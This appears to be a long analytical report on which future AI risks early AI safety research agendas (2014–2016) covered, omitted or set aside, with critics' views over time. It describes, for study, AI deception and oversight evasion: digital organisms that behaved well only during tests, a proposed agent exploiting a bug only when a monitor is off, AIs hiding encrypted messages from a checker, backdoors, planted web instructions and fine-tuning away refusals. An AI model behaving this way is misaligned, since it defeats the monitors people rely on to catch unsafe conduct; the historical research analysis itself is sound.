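Critics also tend to quote only the warnings that came true. In one short paper, Yampolskiy mentioned four of the six test omissions: deliberate misuse, tampering with a safe system, groups of AIs, and machines that pretend to be harmless for years. Quoted alone, these warnings make the paper look prophetic, but Yampolskiy also warned about AI programs hidden in signals from aliens, software that might emerge from running "junk" DNA on a suitable computer, and a cosmic ray that flips the one bit keeping a machine friendly.

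The structure of the taxonomy makes hits even easier to find. Yampolskiy divided dangerous AI by time (before or after release) and by cause (someone's intention, a mistake, the environment or the AI itself). Nearly any future disaster will fit one of the resulting eight categories. The taxonomy is therefore useful for sorting dangers, but finding a category for a danger does not mean that Yampolskiy foresaw it.

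Private discussion leaves few traces. Taylor and colleagues set aside about fifteen minutes for questions after their talk, but the slides don't record what the audience asked. Sometimes even a result stays out of print for years. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' anecdotes about simulated evolution. In one, Charles Ofria tested each digital organism in a separate environment so that he could remove those that reproduced too fast. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it, which is a simple form of faked good behaviour. Somebody searching only papers from before 2017 could miss this result. In unrecorded conversations, the researchers who wrote the agendas may have heard warnings they should have followed, but also good reasons to leave a problem out.

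Finally, a text may have been in print without being widely known. *The AI risk repository* lists 116 citations for Yampolskiy's taxonomy, but that count is from 2024, and most of the citing papers may be recent. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* cites both *Unethical Research* and *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, but this is weak evidence that either was widely known, because Yampolskiy and Winfield co-wrote the citing paper.

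Evidence of contact between the people involved is more useful. The Future of Life Institute partly funded Yampolskiy's taxonomy, which cites MIRI's 2014 agenda. By August 2016 that agenda was due to appear in a book Yampolskiy was helping to edit. MIRI's researchers could therefore have found the warnings about misuse without much trouble. These links are weaker evidence about *Concrete Problems*, most of whose authors worked elsewhere. The hidden commands reached general readers late. Nextgov's *The Demon Voice That Can Control Your Smartphone* covered them in January 2017, half a year after the last agenda.

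### Three warnings that have mattered little so far

We also have to apply the scale to warnings that faded, to learn whether a place on it means much. Three such warnings from the same documents can serve as a control.

Brain emulation means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as a program. It has a section in the 2015 survey and a heading in Mallah's landscape. The survey's contributors asked whether emulation would arrive before AI modelled on the brain, and whether people could make a safe superintelligence by modifying an emulation. Yampolskiy warned that uploading an unvetted person would put human greed and envy into a much more powerful machine. As of 2026, nobody has emulated a human brain, and the leading AI systems came from training neural networks on text.

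The second warning was about the moral choices of self-driving cars. Vanderelst and Winfield opened their paper with a car that must swerve into either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother. The survey's contributors asked how a car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain and expensive damage, and whether such trade-offs should follow national standards. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, and their safety has been a serious public issue, but mostly for reasons other than such choices. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, for example, its software had failed to classify the person correctly.

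The third is more technical. Suppose a program acts only when it can prove, in a formal system *T*, that the action is safe, and it is designing a smarter successor that follows the same rule. To show that the successor's actions will be safe, the program could argue that anything the successor proves must be true. This argument requires *T* to prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*" for every relevant statement *P*. But by a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, *T* can prove that sentence only if it can already prove *P*. The program can therefore rely on the successor's proofs only for statements it could have proved itself, which defeats the purpose of building a smarter successor.

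Soares and Fallenstein called this the Löbian obstacle, posed it as an open problem, and reported partial solutions in simplified models. Both of the longer lists include it. It has had little effect on practice because developers train a new network and test it, rather than using an older one to prove formally that the new one is safe. The obstacle could still become important if people begin relying on machines to verify their successors, so it is too early to call it a false alarm.

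All three warnings had become research problems by 2015, as early as most of the six test omissions and earlier than some. The survey presented both brain emulation and the detection of deceptive machines as questions for researchers, and a reader in 2016 could not have told from their form which would matter ten years later.

Three examples are too few to measure how often such warnings fade, and they were chosen with hindsight, as were the six omissions. Grading twenty questions drawn at random from the survey would be a fairer control.

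## What the authors said they were leaving out, and why

Authors can leave out a problem because they chose not to cover it or because they never noticed it. Searching old texts rarely shows which, but the authors' statements of scope sometimes do.

### How the authors set their limits

Soares and Fallenstein gave the fullest account. They mainly chose topics that met four criteria:

- Tractable: researchers could start making progress at once. Most of the work on making an actual superhuman system safe would have to wait until somebody had a design for one.
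- Uncrowded: few people were working on the problem, and ordinary AI research might not solve it.
- Focused: a solution would help people make AI systems safe, rather than just more intelligent.
- Unsafe to delegate: people could not leave the problem to an early AI system. If a system has reasons to deceive its programmers, they cannot trust it to work out how to remove those reasons.

*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* calls program verification (proving that software meets its specification) "absolutely crucial" for very reliable programs, but omits it mainly because "a vibrant community is already actively studying the topic".

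They also checked their own topics against the criteria. They admitted that some people thought decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded like general AI theory, and that progress on them might help anyone build more intelligent machines. They kept both because they expected the theory to help most with safety.

Amodei and colleagues limited themselves to accidents and to problems "ready for experimentation today". In their introduction, they said they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy. Near the end, under "Related Efforts", they listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as subjects they were not covering, and gave a question for each. In a footnote, they distinguished security from abuse. A criminal who fools a face recognition system is attacking somebody else's AI, which is a security problem, while one who trains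 a "smart hacker" system to break into a website is abusing AI.

Russell and colleagues wrote that their examples should "by no means be construed as an exhaustive list" and gave no criteria for choosing them. The disclaimer makes clear that they did not claim the list was complete. But any author can add such a sentence to any list, so it does not show that they considered a particular problem and decided to leave it out.

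Taylor and colleagues also said that their list was not exhaustive. They recommended the 2014 agenda and *Concrete Problems* for other research problems, and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's paper on research priorities for a general overview.

Their agenda depended on a guess about how AI would develop. When MIRI announced the work in May 2016, it said it aimed to find out what would happen if techniques like the machine learning of the day led to AGI. Jessica Taylor's talk that August, which Taylor and colleagues published in written form in 2017, listed three assumptions: that future AI would resemble more powerful versions of current machine learning, that AGI might arrive within about twenty years, and that building AI for particular tasks, such as curing cancer, was worthwhile. Taylor was "not confident that all three" were true, but thought they deserved about as much attention as the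 most likely alternatives.

The method followed from the first assumption. Taylor took a task that current systems performed, supposed that their scores would keep rising, and asked what would go wrong. For the story-writing AI, the answers were plagiarism, hidden messages and manipulation of the human judge. The method gave no reason to ask who had requested the story or what they wanted it for, because neither changes as scores rise.

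### Where the six omissions stand

The table shows how each agenda dealt with the six test omissions. "Research" means the authors asked for work on the problem or on something close to it, so the problem does not count as an omission from that agenda. "Set aside" means they named the problem, or a category that contains it, and left it out.

| Problem | Soares and Fallenstein | Russell and colleagues | Amodei and colleagues | Taylor and colleagues |
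|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Set aside, as philosophy | Research | Set aside, as abuse | Silent |
| Faked good behaviour | Research | Silent | Mentioned | Research |
| Measurement of dangerous capabilities | Silent | Research | Silent | Silent |
| Removable safety training | Silent | Silent | Set aside, under abuse | Silent |
| Hostile instructions hidden in text | Silent | Research, under security | Set aside, under security | Mentioned |
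| AI agents acting together | Research | Research | Mentioned | Mentioned |

On misuse, Soares and Fallenstein warned of "a moral hazard of extraordinary proportions" if a few people had total control of a superintelligent system. But they largely left such questions to philosophy and did not discuss ordinary criminals. Russell and colleagues thought attackers would probably use AI in cyberattacks, and called for research on preventing the harm. Taylor and colleagues asked how to keep a system in line with its operators' interests, which does not prevent misuse if the operators mean harm.

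Taylor and colleagues explained that a system has reason to fake good behaviour if its programmers would fix a fault in its objective once they found it. They wanted research on supervising "potentially deceptive" systems. Amodei and colleagues suggested trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved system would not exploit. They warned that a capable system might "see through" the trap and do less obvious harm elsewhere, but proposed no research on that possibility.

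Russell and colleagues came closest to proposing that dangerous capabilities be measured when they asked for secure test-beds for AI systems "at a variety of capability levels". Soares and Fallenstein argued that even extensive testing could not justify trusting a superhuman system, which may explain why they proposed no tests. But testing can reveal that a system is dangerous even if it cannot prove the system safe, so their argument does not justify leaving out this kind of measurement.

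The "Related Efforts" list covers two of the omissions only by naming their categories, abuse and security. Someone who downloads a model and trains away its refusals controls the system, so any harm they do with it is abuse. Planting commands in a web page to attack another person's system is a security problem. Naming a category is enough to show readers that the agenda leaves out problems of that kind, but it is weak evidence that the authors had imagined these particular ones. Taylor and colleagues also mentioned attackers, including spammers who reword their messages to get past a filter, but only to explain why a system may meet inputs unlike its training data.

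As for agents acting together, Russell and colleagues expected that networked AI systems would need ways to decide which other systems to trust. Amodei and colleagues noted in a footnote that when one AI delegates work to others, those others may not serve its real goals. Taylor and colleagues imagined an AI that draws cats and hides encrypted messages to another AI in the pictures. A third AI checking the pictures could not tell the messages from random noise, even if it were more intelligent than the other two.

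All three entries marked "set aside" for *Concrete Problems* follow from one decision, to write only about accidents.

### Crowded fields with empty corners

Avoiding crowded subjects is usually sensible, because one more researcher adds less to a large field than to a tiny one. But the part of a crowded field that matters can be nearly empty, as it would be if only five of the 500 people verifying software worked on neural networks.

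Amodei and colleagues praised researchers who had formally verified the US federal system for preventing aircraft collisions, but noted that such work had seldom dealt with modern machine learning, where formal verification was often not feasible. Russell and colleagues cited a few attempts to verify neural networks and thought much remained to be done.

For other topics, Soares and Fallenstein did distinguish between a subject that had been studied and a question that had been answered. Philosophers had studied decision theory since Pascal, but the agenda included it because no existing theory answered their question. The agenda also included one unusual kind of verification. They wrote that existing techniques might ensure that a military drone obeyed its rules of engagement, but not that an AI general running a whole war would behave. They did not ask whether those techniques would work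 on an ordinary neural network, which is partly excusable because they were trying not to assume any particular way of building AI. It was reasonable to leave out the verification of conventional software, but the reason they gave does not extend to systems that learn.

The criterion does not excuse leaving out misuse either, since Pistono and Yampolskiy still found almost no work on it in 2016. A better excuse is that misuse was hard to turn into research problems.

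*Concrete Problems* shows that a topic that is already well studied can still be worth including in a research agenda. Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of their five problems, but included it partly because researchers had not tried many of the existing methods with deep neural networks. The same argument would have supported including verification in the 2014 agenda.

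According to MIRI, the 2014 agenda started with the long-term problems that people understood least, while *Concrete Problems* started with the problems "most applicable to systems today". A problem could fit neither principle if it was too practical for MIRI's theorists and impossible to try on existing systems, as removable safety training was in 2016.

### Waiting until a problem is ready for experiments

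There were good reasons to prefer problems that researchers could test. Olah (2016) described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative" in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post that announced the paper. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) noted that many machine learning researchers had wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet. An experiment could answer those researchers and could also show that an idea was wrong.

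The criterion does little harm if the problems of advanced AI already appear in weaker systems. Amodei seems to have believed something close to this. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) summarises his view that the most valuable safety research is also substantially useful for solving present problems. But if some dangers appear only in more capable systems, a list chosen this way will miss them until late. Faked good behaviour looked like such a danger in 2016, when few systems could tell when they were being tested.

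But authors can sometimes make a problem ready to study. Amodei and colleagues observed that work on reward hacking had been mostly theoretical, so they proposed experiments with a "delusion box", which lets an agent in a simulated world falsify what it sees. For side effects, they suggested a room full of vases, with the layout changed on every attempt so that the agent cannot just memorise a safe path.

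They could have tested trip wires in a similar way. Suppose a game has a bug that gives extra points, a monitor that deducts points when it catches an agent using the bug, and a light that shows when the monitor is on. Researchers could train an agent on the game and see whether it learned to use the bug only when the light was off. Learning algorithms of 2016 could probably have learned to do this, and Charles Ofria's digital organisms had already evolved to behave differently during a test.

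The experiment would have revealed little about a machine that understands its situation and plans to deceive people, because the agent would only have learned two habits. But the vases are also far from the accidents the authors feared. The requirement that a problem be ready for experiments therefore only partly excuses leaving out faked good behaviour. It is much easier to invent such an experiment in 2026, when we know which sentence in the paper to build on.

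The list left out hostile instructions because it was restricted to accidents. Readiness doesn't explain the omission, since Vaidya and colleagues had described attacks through hidden voice commands in 2015, and researchers had been fooling image classifiers for even longer.

### Leaving abuse to others

Setting a problem aside is easier to defend when somebody else is working on it. The references in "Related Efforts" show roughly what other work Amodei and colleagues could point to. The section cites six works each for fairness and security, four each for transparency and policy, two for privacy, and one for abuse, which was an open letter about autonomous weapons rather than a piece of research.

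The authors were only listing examples, so the counts are a crude measure. But the counts fit Pistono and Yampolskiy's complaint from the month before, and all of this evidence dates from 2016. Readers interested in security could follow the references to an established field, while those interested in abuse would have found almost nothing to join. In the airship example, the committee left sabotage to the police, but there was not yet much of an equivalent for the abuse of AI.

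The authors may still have been right to exclude abuse. They were mostly machine learning researchers, preventing crime takes different expertise, and a critic would have to say which of the five problems abuse should have replaced. The way they presented the exclusion is harder to defend. They wrote that research on all six subjects had "both urgency and great promise", without saying that one of them had hardly any researchers. They also did not mention abuse in the introduction.

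One more sentence would have been enough to warn readers. These authors had named the danger, so they knew of it, unlike the anaesthetist in *Roe v Minister of Health*. The criticism is fair, but it is only that they left out a sentence, not a whole research programme.

### When readers forget the limits

Readers can also mistake a short list for the whole field. The title *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* made this mistake easy, and Amodei and colleagues mentioned in passing that people often used "AI safety" to mean reducing the risk of accidents. Neither post announcing the paper mentioned the six excluded subjects. Olah's post listed the five problems, and OpenAI's described the work needed alongside making AI smarter as "preventing accidents". Olah was one of the paper's authors, and another, Paul Christiano, co-wrote the OpenAI post, so they share some responsibility for any misunderstanding.

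The introduction to 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017) still described the paper's limited scope accurately, as dangerous behaviour that designers do not intend.

Anthropic, an AI company whose founders include Amodei and Olah, later recorded its founders discussing the company's origins. One recalled wanting to work on AI safety in 2016 and hearing from some people that it required being "super good at decision theory". Decision theory was one of six topics in the 2014 agenda, and Soares and Fallenstein had called for more research on aligning superintelligence whether or not it followed their plan.

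In the same conversation, the founders remembered a colleague asking, after they had built the language model GPT-3, whether they had heard of "something called trust and safety". Companies use that name for teams that deal with fraud and other abuse, and the colleague had run such teams at the payments company Stripe. One of the founders also remembered using the earlier model GPT-2 to write fake news articles and worrying about the consequences for policy, so people who thought of safety as preventing accidents had not necessarily forgotten about misuse. The founders were telling stories to friends, and neither memory establishes what the agenda's readers generally believed.

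### How the authors explained themselves later

The most useful explanation came two months after the paper's publication, before anyone knew how AI would develop. In an interview recorded in Conn (2016), *Transcript*, Amodei said that the relevant machine learning papers were scattered across unconnected areas, and many were old. He wanted to bring them together and update them for neural networks. He also found Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's work on machines smarter than people thought-provoking, but believed that researchers should, "for now", stick to the kinds of systems that people had already built. The paper was meant for the "middle space" between these two bodies of work.

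This account adds to the official criteria, because a paper that is partly a review will favour problems that already have a literature. That put abuse, and any danger that only a few people had described, at a disadvantage.

Anthropic's founders gave a different emphasis when they discussed the paper years later. Amodei remembered starting it partly to put off another project. Another speaker, apparently Olah, called it "almost a kind of political project". Many researchers did not take safety seriously, so the authors collected problems that people would find reasonable and recruited credible co-authors from several institutions. This speaker also remembered talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing the paper.

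Documents from 2016 support part of that memory. Conn watched four White House meetings on AI that summer, where researchers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. The paper's acknowledgements name 29 people, and both launch posts stress cooperation between institutions. The authors clearly wanted broad support, but none of these documents says that they rejected a problem because colleagues would dislike it. We should therefore be careful about using the "political project" to explain any particular gap.

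The same speaker said that the paper's contents had not held up well and were "not really the right problems", but that it had succeeded in building agreement. The speaker deserves some credit for candour, but made this judgement knowing that language models took over, and turned a disappointing list into a success by giving it a different purpose. The judgement is evidence of how one author rates the list now. The interview from August 2016 is better evidence of what the authors were trying to do that June.

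## What critics said at the time and what they said later

The value of a criticism as evidence depends on when the critic made it. A complaint from 2014 shows what an attentive reader could find wrong with an agenda before anyone knew how AI would develop. A critic writing in 2026 may be equally right, but has seen which problems became serious and, as the memory experiments suggest, may misremember what seemed obvious earlier.

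### Readers of the 2014 agenda

Soares announced MIRI's first agenda in December 2014 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. One reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. This reader thought that safety and capability had to develop together, and that an agenda that neither included building AI nor followed it might need revising.

Soares answered with the history of chess. In the 1830s, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it. More than a century later, Claude Shannon explained how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by checking every possible continuation, and practical programs built on that idea. Soares thought AI researchers were still in Poe's position, because they could not say how to build a reliable general intelligence even with unlimited computing power.

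Mark Friedenbach, a bitcoin developer who worked on AI in his spare time, doubted that any such theory existed. He argued that the human brain was the only known general intelligence, and that evolution had assembled it from rules of thumb. He wanted MIRI to work with people who were building AI in a similar way, such as the OpenCog project. Soares replied that the solution would take more than a bigger database of common sense or "deeper neural networks".

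Friedenbach and Soares were each partly right. Larger networks have since taken AI much further than Soares's reply suggests, without a new theory of intelligence, but little of that progress came from OpenCog. Friedenbach also wrote that a human-like AI would not deceive its operators, because it wouldn't know deception was possible unless someone taught it. He thought keeping a dangerous AI off the internet was an obvious rule. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, expected people to have strong incentives to give AI systems more freedom than that, and in 2026 models routinely browse the web for their users.

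One reader asked whether the agenda assumed that people agree on what "human interests" are. Soares said the question was far from solved but not yet very technical, so the agenda did not discuss it much. Someone else compared the agenda to repairing a car before deciding where to drive it. They added in brackets that it would be a pity if another person stole the car, which is about as close as the discussion came to deliberate misuse.

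### Open Philanthropy's doubts about MIRI

In 2016 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 but said it had strong reservations about MIRI's research. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had reviewed five of MIRI's papers. The reviews suggested that the work had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other technical research, though Open Philanthropy called this conclusion "particularly tentative".

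Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published a longer assessment in 2017 of four of the six topics in MIRI's agenda: world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. Dewey found no case in which anyone had used a complete theory of this kind to predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. Few AI researchers were enthusiastic about the work, and even some who took the risks seriously were not. Dewey thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to check with a person when unsure.

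Dewey estimated about a 20 percent chance that MIRI's theory would significantly help people build safe systems if it reached maturity and little other safety research existed. Allowing for the alternative, Dewey lowered the estimate to about 10 percent. That was still enough for Dewey to want the work to continue at its current size, partly because nobody else was likely to do it.

Soares replied with another analogy, the programming language C. In the early 1970s, its designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character rather than store its length. The choice looked minor, but programmers have been dealing with the resulting security holes ever since. Soares expected some early decisions in AI design to be like that, and hoped better theory would help people make them well. Logical uncertainty was on the list because any system that reasons about the physical world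 has to deal with it, not because Soares had a particular disaster in mind.

Dewey's doubts have held up fairly well. The leading systems do learn from human examples and feedback, and MIRI's theory has had little visible part in building them. But Dewey was estimating what would happen if the theory matured, and it has not, so events have not really tested the estimate. Not all the judges were disinterested. Dewey gave the technical advisers' opinion more weight than any other evidence of what researchers thought. In 2017 those advisers included Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had both co-written *Concrete Problems*, and Dewey took the alternative largely from Christiano's writing.

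These early critics mostly objected to what was on the list. Dewey did mention that a system might behave well until it was powerful, but neither Dewey nor the LessWrong readers complained that the agenda lacked research on misuse, dangerous capabilities, safety training that could be removed, or hostile instructions. They knew the subject and were looking for faults, so this is some evidence that the gaps were hard to see, though not strong evidence, because a discussion of decision theory attracts people who care about decision theory. In 2016, Pistono and Yampolskiy, who were interested in crime, noticed the neglect of misuse.

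### Two different complaints from 2020

By 2020 critics could compare several agendas. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote that they knew of no technical agenda that explicitly discussed at length the risk that AI could cause human extinction. They suggested several reasons, including that computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their work might do and that the association with science fiction put some academics off. Their claim depends on the words "at length", since Soares and Fallenstein did warn that a superintelligent system might take resources that people need.

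Critch and Krueger objected more specifically to research that imagines one person instructing one AI system. As soon as that works, they argued, other people will want to share control of the system or build their own. An optimist could reply that people would then cooperate, as governments did in 1987 when they agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. A pessimist could point to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when competing trading programs reacted to one another and prices collapsed within minutes. Critch and Krueger did not try to settle which outcome was more likely, but they thought it wise to study the problem before anyone needed the answer.

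The 29 research directions in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES) touch on five of the six test omissions. The paper covers developers who release a dangerous system out of malice, and systems that hide their abilities or their real aims. It discusses what resources a developer would need to build a system nobody could stop, so that regulators would know when to inspect. It also discusses how to prevent people from modifying a released system in ways that make it unsafe, and compares this to making sure that nobody can drug an employee who has access to the company's bank account. The paper appeared in June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, so it was possible to think of these problems before chatbots were widespread. But it came four years after *Concrete Problems*, and its list was much longer.

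In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems in the original paper with real incidents. They describe theirs as a workshop paper and cite nothing later than 2020, so the argument probably dates from 2020 rather than 2024.

The critics chose two car crashes as examples for safe exploration. In the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona, the test car's human operator had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review recordings of how operators behaved, but rarely did. American crash investigators attributed the crash to the company's "inadequate safety culture". The other crash happened near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have taken over but did not, and died. The investigators blamed the driver's reliance on the automation and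 the car's poor monitoring of whether drivers were paying attention. In both cases a human was supposed to be able to intervene, but this safeguard failed because of how people behaved.

Raji and Dobbe's example of negative side effects was the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations using its customers' records. A customer sued over the loss of privacy, and Netflix cancelled plans for another contest. Raji and Dobbe argue that such harm is not always an accident, since a company may knowingly accept harm that falls on people with less power. They also include the harms of building a system, such as poor pay for workers who label disturbing material and the energy that training consumes.

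For scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe described a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a hospital in Houston had spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the system from using patients' records, so it learned from official guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. When a new drug was approved in 2018 based on data from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, Watson did not change its recommendations. Raji and Dobbe present the project's closure as a result of such failures. But the article they cite for the closure appeared in 2017, so Watson's failure to respond to the 2018 approval cannot have contributed to it.

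The strongest of these criticisms concerns people who trust automation too much. Researchers had described the problem by 1997, and it would have mattered for any robot with a human supervisor. The Netflix case is weaker, because Amodei and colleagues had openly set privacy aside. Raji and Dobbe also picked all the cases to fit the paper's definitions, so the cases cannot show how often the definitions miss something important.

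None of the six test omissions appears in their argument. A critic who based the test cases on these incidents in 2020 might have chosen inattentive supervisors, careless companies and badly paid labellers.

### The revised list of 2021

Hendrycks and colleagues said that recent large models had prompted their new list. As an example of an unexpected ability, they cited ordinary users' discovery that an image generator produced much better pictures if they added "generated by Unreal Engine", a reference to video game software, to the request. A dangerous ability could also stay hidden until after release, so they proposed a growing collection of tests for hazardous abilities. They also suggested hiding known faults in models to see whether the tests found them, and warned that a model that seems to have lost a dangerous ability may only be concealing it.

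They also wrote about backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker builds into a model during training. A face recognition system might work normally for years but open the door to anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. On misuse, they suggested software that flags unusual requests, and worried that someone could fine-tune a good model for hacking.

Even this list, written with hindsight, has gaps. It has no separate section on cooperation among AI systems. It describes attackers who alter images, disguise malicious software and poison training data, but none who plant commands in a web page for a model in use to read. Nicholas Carlini, one of the four authors, had helped produce the hidden voice commands of 2016. Another, John Schulman, was working in 2021 on WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could browse the internet, according to *What just happened?* (2026) by Richard Ngo, a former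 DeepMind and OpenAI researcher. Since they left out planted commands in 2021 despite this experience, it is hard to call the same omission careless in 2016.

The group also chose its problems partly to attract people. Hendrycks wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that agendas devoted only to AGI "will not scale sufficiently", and he hoped to win over machine learning researchers with interesting problems and prestige. *Concrete Problems* had sought broad support too, so a critic who thinks this aim distorted its list of problems should suspect the same of the group's later list.

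### The retrospectives of 2025 and 2026

Wei Dai, a cryptocurrency pioneer, argued on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, in 2025 that MIRI's plan in about 2013 was a bad one. MIRI wanted a small group to build a friendly AI powerful enough to change the world. Dai thought the evidence available then was enough to reject the plan, because a small team working quickly and in secret could not get its ideas properly checked. Cryptographers have found flaws in systems that had supposedly been proven secure, years after publication, even though a whole field had reason to look for them. The criticism applies to MIRI's strategy more than to the research topics in its agenda.

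Dai could cite a message from 2004 urging MIRI, under its earlier name, to consider publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and exploring other approaches. Dai withdrew the post for a time to look for more evidence, and remarked that what everyone on the forum had known 12 years earlier now required "hard-to-find evidence to establish". Dai also changed a phrase about an AI that would "take over the world" after other members objected. One defender replied that somebody was going to build such an AI anyway, and that a larger and more bureaucratic project would probably have done no better.

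Ngo complains in a series of five posts that safety researchers helped speed up the technology they worried about. *What just happened?* treats *Concrete Problems* as an early step in a turn towards practical work on existing systems. Several people who made that turn then developed training on human feedback at OpenAI, and this method helped make ChatGPT easy to use. OpenAI's evaluators preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect without the method.

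In 2017 Dewey faulted the theorists for neglecting something much like training on human judgement, and nine years later another critic faulted the practical researchers for having done it. They could both be right, since a method can make a system both safer and more popular, but an author in 2016 could not have satisfied both of them.

Well before ChatGPT, it was fair to ask whether safety research might speed up AI. Soares and Fallenstein made this question one of their criteria for choosing topics in 2014. Amodei and colleagues gave no such criterion, so the 2014 example lends some support to the later complaint on this point.

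Ngo is less reliable about Dewey. Ngo writes that Dewey deferred to researchers who did not yet take the risk from AGI seriously, but Dewey relied most on advisers who did. Ngo also now works on the kind of theory in the 2014 agenda, and acknowledges having a stake in it. Some people who replied had the opposite incentive. One contributor to MIRI's early theory called it an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy with little connection to the AI that companies are building now. Another reader thought Amodei's and Christiano's outlook had held up better than anyone else's. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* also argues that some of the older worries do not apply to language models, and guesses that researchers have done 10 to 20 percent of the necessary work.

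### Which complaints came first

The table puts these complaints in order, together with two from earlier in the report.

| Year | Critic | Alleged gap | Test omissions among the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | LessWrong readers | Contact with real AI development, and whose interests count | None |
| 2016 | Pistono and Yampolskiy | How someone might design AI to do harm | Deliberate misuse |
| 2017 | Dewey | Systems that learn to reason from people | None |
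| 2018 | Everitt and colleagues | Systems made of many agents | AI agents acting together |
| 2020 | Critch and Krueger | Human extinction, and many people using many AI systems | All except hostile instructions |
| 2020 (published 2024) | Raji and Dobbe | Companies, users and the people affected | None |
| 2021 | Hendrycks and colleagues | Misuse, surprising abilities, hidden behaviour and cyberattacks | Deliberate misuse, faked good behaviour, measurement of dangerous capabilities |
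| 2025 | Dai | Outside checks on a small team | None |
| 2026 | Ngo | Whether safety research speeds up AI | None |

Critics made two complaints as early as 2014 that were not prompted by language models. One was that some of the research was too far from working systems, which critics repeated in 2017 and 2020. The other concerned whose interests an AI should serve, a question that came up twice more in 2020. Critics also raised the problem of many agents in 2018 and 2020, before developers were dividing large jobs among teams of agents.

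Other complaints came after the events that prompted them. Hendrycks and colleagues made testing for unexpected abilities a priority once large models had started to show them. Ngo found very little public discussion before ChatGPT of whether the safety community should criticise the companies building AGI. The table does not include hostile instructions hidden in text, even though security researchers had demonstrated a similar attack using hidden spoken commands by 2015.

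### Whether the early writers were right more often

Defenders of the early AI safety community say that it saw the future better than its critics did. Dylan Matthews made this case in 2026 on the EA Forum, a site for effective altruism (EA), which is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. In 2015, as a journalist, Matthews attended one of the movement's conferences and wrote an article worrying that speculation about AI was distracting it from poverty and animal welfare. Matthews has since called this judgement "extremely, extremely" obviously wrong and now has much more trust in the people who were worried about AI. This admission deserves weight, though Matthews now works for the former Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety.

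The early writers did better than people who dismissed the subject. Ngo recalls that the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about the risk from AGI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. It is much less clear that the early writers did better than critics who shared their concern. Dewey was sceptical of MIRI's theory and seems to have been mostly right. The early writers also disagreed among themselves. Christiano expected AI to improve more gradually than Eliezer Yudkowsky did, and Ngo thinks Christiano's view has held up better.

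Expecting AI to be important is also different from knowing which problems to work on. Someone could have predicted in 2015 that AI would transform the economy and still left misuse off a list of research topics. A reader of Matthews's post accepted that the community had been right about the pace of AI but doubted that it had done much to make AI safer.

Both sides tend to choose examples that suit them. Ngo quotes the most dismissive academics, and complained that Dai was so intent on showing MIRI's bad judgement that Dai probably exaggerated it. Matthews names three people from the 2015 conference who took AI seriously: Chris Olah; Amanda Askell, who shapes the personality of Anthropic's Claude models; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety organisation Redwood Research. But Matthews says that most of the names were unfamiliar at the time and that some are now forgotten. The people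 Matthews remembers after eleven years are likely to be those who became well known. A fairer test would check what everyone on the conference's attendance list had predicted.

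## If deep reinforcement learning had stayed dominant

Some of the six omissions may matter only because developers turned to language models. One way to find out which is to imagine that developers had stayed with deep reinforcement learning, and ask which of the omitted problems would still be serious. The unexpected change of paradigm can excuse an omission only if the problem would not have been serious under deep reinforcement learning.

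### What people expected in 2016

In 2015, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, described a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score. After hundreds of hours of play, it beat professional games testers at 47 percent of the games. In March 2016, another DeepMind program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world.

Amodei and colleagues opened *Concrete Problems* with advances like these and named three trends that made research on accidents more pressing. Reinforcement learning was becoming more promising, and some of their problems made sense only for systems that learn by acting. Agents and their surroundings were becoming more complex, so a robot could break more things and find more ways to cheat. Systems were also becoming more autonomous, so people would have fewer chances to correct them. *Concrete Problems*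 used reinforcement learning and supervised learning as its examples. It noted that these were "not the only possible paradigms", but expected similar issues in others.

Paul Christiano, one of those authors, was more explicit in a 2016 article. He wrote that if people built superhuman AI without any new insight into intelligence, they would most likely train it by reinforcement learning.

AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by trial and error in games against itself. Language models now go through much the same two steps with text in place of Go moves, so the AI of 2026 has more in common with the AI of 2016 than the office robot suggests.

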